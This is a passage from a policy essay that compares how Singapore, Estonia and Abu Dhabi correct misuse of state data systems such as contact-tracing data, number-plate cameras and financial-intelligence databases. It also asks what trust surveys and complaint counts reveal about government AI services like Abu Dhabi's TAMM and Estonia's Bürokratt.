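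On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament from the ruling party asked whether the police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, replied that they could, because the criminal procedure code lets them demand any data for an investigation. They had already done so in a murder case. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the app, said he had not thought of the code when he made his earlier promise. He later told Parliament that a member of the public had alerted him to the problem in late October, more than two months before the government disclosed it.

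On 2 February, 29 days after the disclosure, Parliament passed a law that limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. When the government wound down the programme in early 2023, it said it had deleted the identifiable data except for records from the murder case.

Public anger had an effect, even in a parliament with a dominant ruling party. But the law did not restore the original promise, because it let the police keep access for the most serious crimes. The data protection commission had no formal role, and the problem became public only because someone asked the right question and a minister answered it truthfully. The same question about an AI agent's logs could be harder to ask, since few people outside the government would know what the logs contain.

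### Estonia's number-plate cameras

Estonia's police had used automatic number-plate cameras for over a decade when journalists drew attention to them in April 2025. The network had grown to more than 200 cameras without a dedicated law or a parliamentary debate, according to ERR News' *Government approves road safety plan after striking off references to speed cameras*. It took around 20 million pictures a month, and several ministers said they had not known about it. The police argued that existing policing laws gave them enough authority.

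Igor Taro, the interior minister, suspended the license plate recognition cameras on 14 May, after the Chancellor of Justice's office and the Data Protection Inspectorate had called for clearer rules. In June, his ministry sent parliament's legal affairs committee a bill to legalize the cameras, and the next day the committee refused to take it up. ERR News' *Riigikogu rejects bill to legalize license plate recognition cameras* reports that the inspectorate, the justice ministry and the chancellor had all raised concerns. The bill would have left access to the database unchanged.

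Parliament passed a different version on 8 October, almost five months after the suspension. The law, Riigikogu's *Politsei ja piirivalve seaduse täiendamise seadus*, lets the police use the pictures to investigate crimes, deal with serious threats and find wanted people or objects. An officer has to enter a case number and a reason for each search. The police may keep a picture for 45 days unless they need it for a case, and must keep a log of searches for two years. They must also publish a summary of a data protection audit every year. The cameras may capture people in or near a car, but the law excludes those images from the data that police may later use.

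The police have also changed how they place cameras. A senior officer said in ERR News' *PPA ready to reintroduce license plate recognition cameras* that in the past they often put up a camera in response to a problem and left it running without checking whether the problem remained. Now, if a camera watches for stolen cars at a junction and thefts there fall, the police have to remove it.

Suspending the cameras had a drawback. The head of the police said that within two weeks there had been several cases the cameras could have helped solve faster, according to ERR News' *Estonian police*. The correction also came late. A former chancellor recalled in ERR News' *Former justice chancellor* (2025) that he had warned parliament about the same issues while in office between 2002 and 2007. Estonia's institutions responded within weeks once the press took an interest, but for years they had done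 little about a system that stood beside public roads.

### The law the president refused to sign

The second dispute concerned a system that Estonia had not yet built. In 2025 parliament passed a law that would have let the Financial Intelligence Unit, which looks for money laundering, combine data from several state registers. The unit could have built profiles and mined the data for suspicious patterns, including among people who were not under suspicion. The data would have been anonymous at first, but the unit could have restored the names when it thought this necessary.

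The law would also have let the unit refuse to tell people what information it held about them whenever an answer would hinder its work, according to a document on the case from the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament. Since the law defined that work very broadly, it was unclear what the unit would ever have had to disclose. The bar association and the Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry wrote to President Alar Karis that the law conflicted with the constitution and EU law, according to the chamber's *Amendments to the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act Are in Conflict*.

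Karis refused to sign the bill in early July. He accepted that the state may keep some data processing secret to fight crime, but said the limits must serve a clear purpose and cannot depend only on an agency's own decision. Ülle Madise, then Chancellor of Justice, said she would probably have gone to the Supreme Court if he had signed. ERR News' *Money laundering 'superdatabase' amendment fails to gain a single Riigikogu vote* reports that when parliament voted again on the unchanged text, no member supported it and 70 voted against. The bill then went back for amendments.

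This was a better correction than the one for the cameras because it came before anyone's data went into the system. But a parliament that unanimously abandons its own law within months probably did not examine it closely before passing it. In her annual overview, the Chancellor of Justice of Estonia (2026) complained that parliament had given up power to ministries. She also suggested that such systems keep appearing because agencies have lost staff to budget cuts, and any sensible manager will look for technology to replace costly labour. The same pressure is behind much of the interest in government AI.

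### What correction costs

The same unit was central to a third dispute, which has taken much longer to settle. The chancellor found that several agencies had made tens of thousands of queries to banks between January 2024 and February 2025 through a new system, the enforcement register. The register had no founding regulation and no outside supervision. Officials viewed about 2,000 bank statements without a legal basis, according to the European Ombudsman's *Chancellor of Justice on Aktuaalne Kaamera, 02.07.2025* (2025).

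She published her findings on 1 July 2025. The justice minister issued the missing regulation a week later, and that summer suspended the Financial Intelligence Unit's access. Parliament did not approve new rules until late October 2026, almost 16 months after the findings. Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026) reports that the unit may ask for a statement only when a specific case requires it and the information is not available in another way. The Data Protection Inspectorate will regularly review the requests. An earlier version of the bill, which the Riigikogu (2026) described in June, also required that people be told when their statement had been requested, but only after at least five years.

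The head of the unit, Matis Mäeker, gave an example of the harm in Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026). If fraudsters stole €700,000 from a Finnish association and moved it to an Estonian bank, his staff would have to tell Finland that they could not say where the money was. The finance minister called the long interruption disproportionate. He has a point, since parliament could have passed limits on the unit's access within a few months, as it did with the cameras. The delay resulted mostly from a failure to legislate, and does not show that the chancellor was wrong to object.

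By the end of October, the new rules still needed the signature of Madise, who was now president. Xinhua's *Ulle Madise elected Estonian president* (2026) reports that 71 of parliament's 101 members voted for her in September. Perhaps only in a small state would the official who found a problem have to decide so soon afterwards whether the solution was good enough. Other bodies are also involved, which helps. Daily Baltic's *National Audit Office begins audit of FIU data requests* (2026) says the office has started its own audit of the unit's queries and expects to publish the results in the third quarter of 2027. The Supreme Court has separately limited the data that the unit can demand from companies, according to ERR News' *Supreme Court caps Financial Intelligence Unit's access to company data*.

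Size cannot explain why these disputes happened in Estonia and not in the UAE, since Abu Dhabi and Dubai also have only a few million residents each. But democracy does not guarantee that governments correct mistakes quickly. Australia, which has a free press and independent courts, ran its automated Robodebt scheme for more than three years before the government admitted in court that a debt was unlawful.

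### What does a trust score of 86% mean?

In the 2026 survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, 86% of people in the UAE said they trusted the government to do the right thing, compared with 53% in 28 other countries, according to Rashid. That survey did not include Estonia, but when the OECD asked Estonians in 2023, just under two in five reported high or moderately high trust in their national government, close to the OECD average. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the difference between their figures is meaningless.

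The makeup of the UAE's population also raises its score. Most residents chose to move there, and those who become unhappy can go home, which excludes them from later surveys of the UAE. Unhappy Estonians are more likely to stay in Estonia and be included in the OECD's survey.

Fear is harder to measure, because people who are afraid to criticise the government may also be afraid to say so. Researchers can get around this with a list experiment. They show half of the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with, not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government". If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one, though no individual has revealed whether they do. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China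 and found, in a 2019 study, that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points.

The gap could be much smaller in the UAE, which is richer than China and provides its residents with good services. Ruba Al Hassan, the Abu Dhabi official, told Rashid that people trust the government because it does what it says it will. This is plausible, and even a score 25 points lower would be above the average in the other countries. But without a list experiment in the UAE, nobody can say how much of the 86% reflects trust rather than caution.

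Trust is also a poor measure of how well a government corrects its mistakes. In 2025, Estonians read about secret cameras and unlawful bank searches because their institutions had exposed them. The news may well have reduced public trust just as the state was becoming more trustworthy.

### Can a democracy copy Abu Dhabi?

Stanciuc (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s AI-native government runs daily life*, writes that Abu Dhabi's approach works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state in a way no democracy could. This claim has some merit, because the services in the TAMM app depend on agencies sharing data, and Abu Dhabi can simply order them to. Rashid credits the emirate's progress partly to money and "the authority to require involvement". Licensed health facilities, for example, must join the emirate's records exchange unless exempt, and those that refuse can lose their licence. By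 August 2025 the exchange held 3.5 billion clinical records from over 3,000 facilities.

A monarchy can also keep to a plan for longer. Abu Dhabi has spent years combining its services without having to defend the project in an election, while Britain dropped its digital ID after a change of prime minister. Some democracies may also not want the result. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice wrote that her country had never agreed to let the state analyse people's lives and then rush to "help" them in the name of proactive services, which is close to what Abu Dhabi is trying to do.

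However, democracies already do several things that supposedly require a monarchy. Estonian law has long required healthcare providers to send records to a national system, though patients can block access to their own. Since 2019, Estonia has also offered family benefits to new parents without waiting for an application. The state learns of the birth from the population register, works out what the family is due and asks the parent to accept. Coalition governments introduced this service, which is narrower than AutoGov but works on the same principle.

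Machine-readable rules depend even less on the type of government. France has had tax and benefit rules as open-source code, called OpenFisca, since 2011, and New Zealand's government experimented with the idea in 2018. Such rules may be more useful in a democracy, because a rejected applicant, a journalist or a judge can compare the code with the law. Abu Dhabi asks residents to confirm a repair before an agency closes their request, and that check would work anywhere.

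The claim therefore seems wrong about the services and partly right about the speed. A democracy that wanted its own AutoGov would have to pass laws on which agencies may share which data, and defend them against people like Madise. Estonia's experience suggests this could take from five months to well over a year for each contested power, and a later parliament could reverse the decision. Some of that time would be wasted, but some would be spent finding faults like those in the first camera bill. Abu Dhabi avoids the delay, so it has to find such faults in other ways or accept them.

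### Do few complaints mean good service?

The number of complaints a government receives about its AI depends on how many mistakes the system makes, how many of the people affected notice, and how many of those dare, or bother, to complain. Few complaints therefore don't necessarily mean few mistakes. Suppose a system in one country makes 1,000 mistakes, half of the people affected notice, and 40% of those complain. The government receives 200 complaints. In another country, the system makes 4,000 mistakes and half of the people affected notice, but only 5% of those complain. That government receives 100 complaints, half as many, although its system makes four times as many mistakes.

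Weak channels are a problem in democracies too. Estonia's new car tax brought the chancellor an enormous number of complaints in 2025, because everyone who owned a car received a bill. The cameras had photographed the same cars for years without a comparable reaction, because most drivers did not know what the cameras did. Similarly, a parent would be more likely to complain if an AI agent wrongly refused her a benefit, because she would receive a letter, than if it failed to offer her one she never knew about.

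What people can safely complain about also matters. Abu Dhabi may well handle reports of broken streetlights better than Estonia does, and residents take no risk by sending them. But it could be risky to object to a whole system, for instance by arguing that the government should not use AI to predict who will become ill.

Even Estonia does little to invite such objections to its best-known AI project, Bürokratt. Sibata Haag França's University of Tartu master's thesis, *Democratic Legitimacy of algorithmic public services across Citizen–System Interfaces* (2026), examined strategies, reports and press articles about the project from 2020 to 2025. Elected politicians clearly supported it, but citizens appeared mainly as users, with little say in how it was run. The thesis relied on documents, so it may have missed informal influence, which matters a lot in a small country. Still, Estonians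 who object to a state system seem to depend on general institutions such as the chancellor and the press. Liberties' *Rule of Law Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes oversight bodies and courts, not ministries, as safeguards.

Two checks could help show whether a lack of complaints reflects good service or people staying silent about mistakes. An independent team could recheck a random sample of an agent's closed cases, including those in which nobody complained. It could also compare groups who use the same service. If the agent made mistakes equally often on citizens' and foreigners' applications, but foreigners complained far less, the complaints channel would be failing foreigners. The UAE could do both checks without changing its political system, and TAMM handles enough transactions to provide a large sample. Outsiders would learn from the checks only if the government published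 the results, including bad ones.
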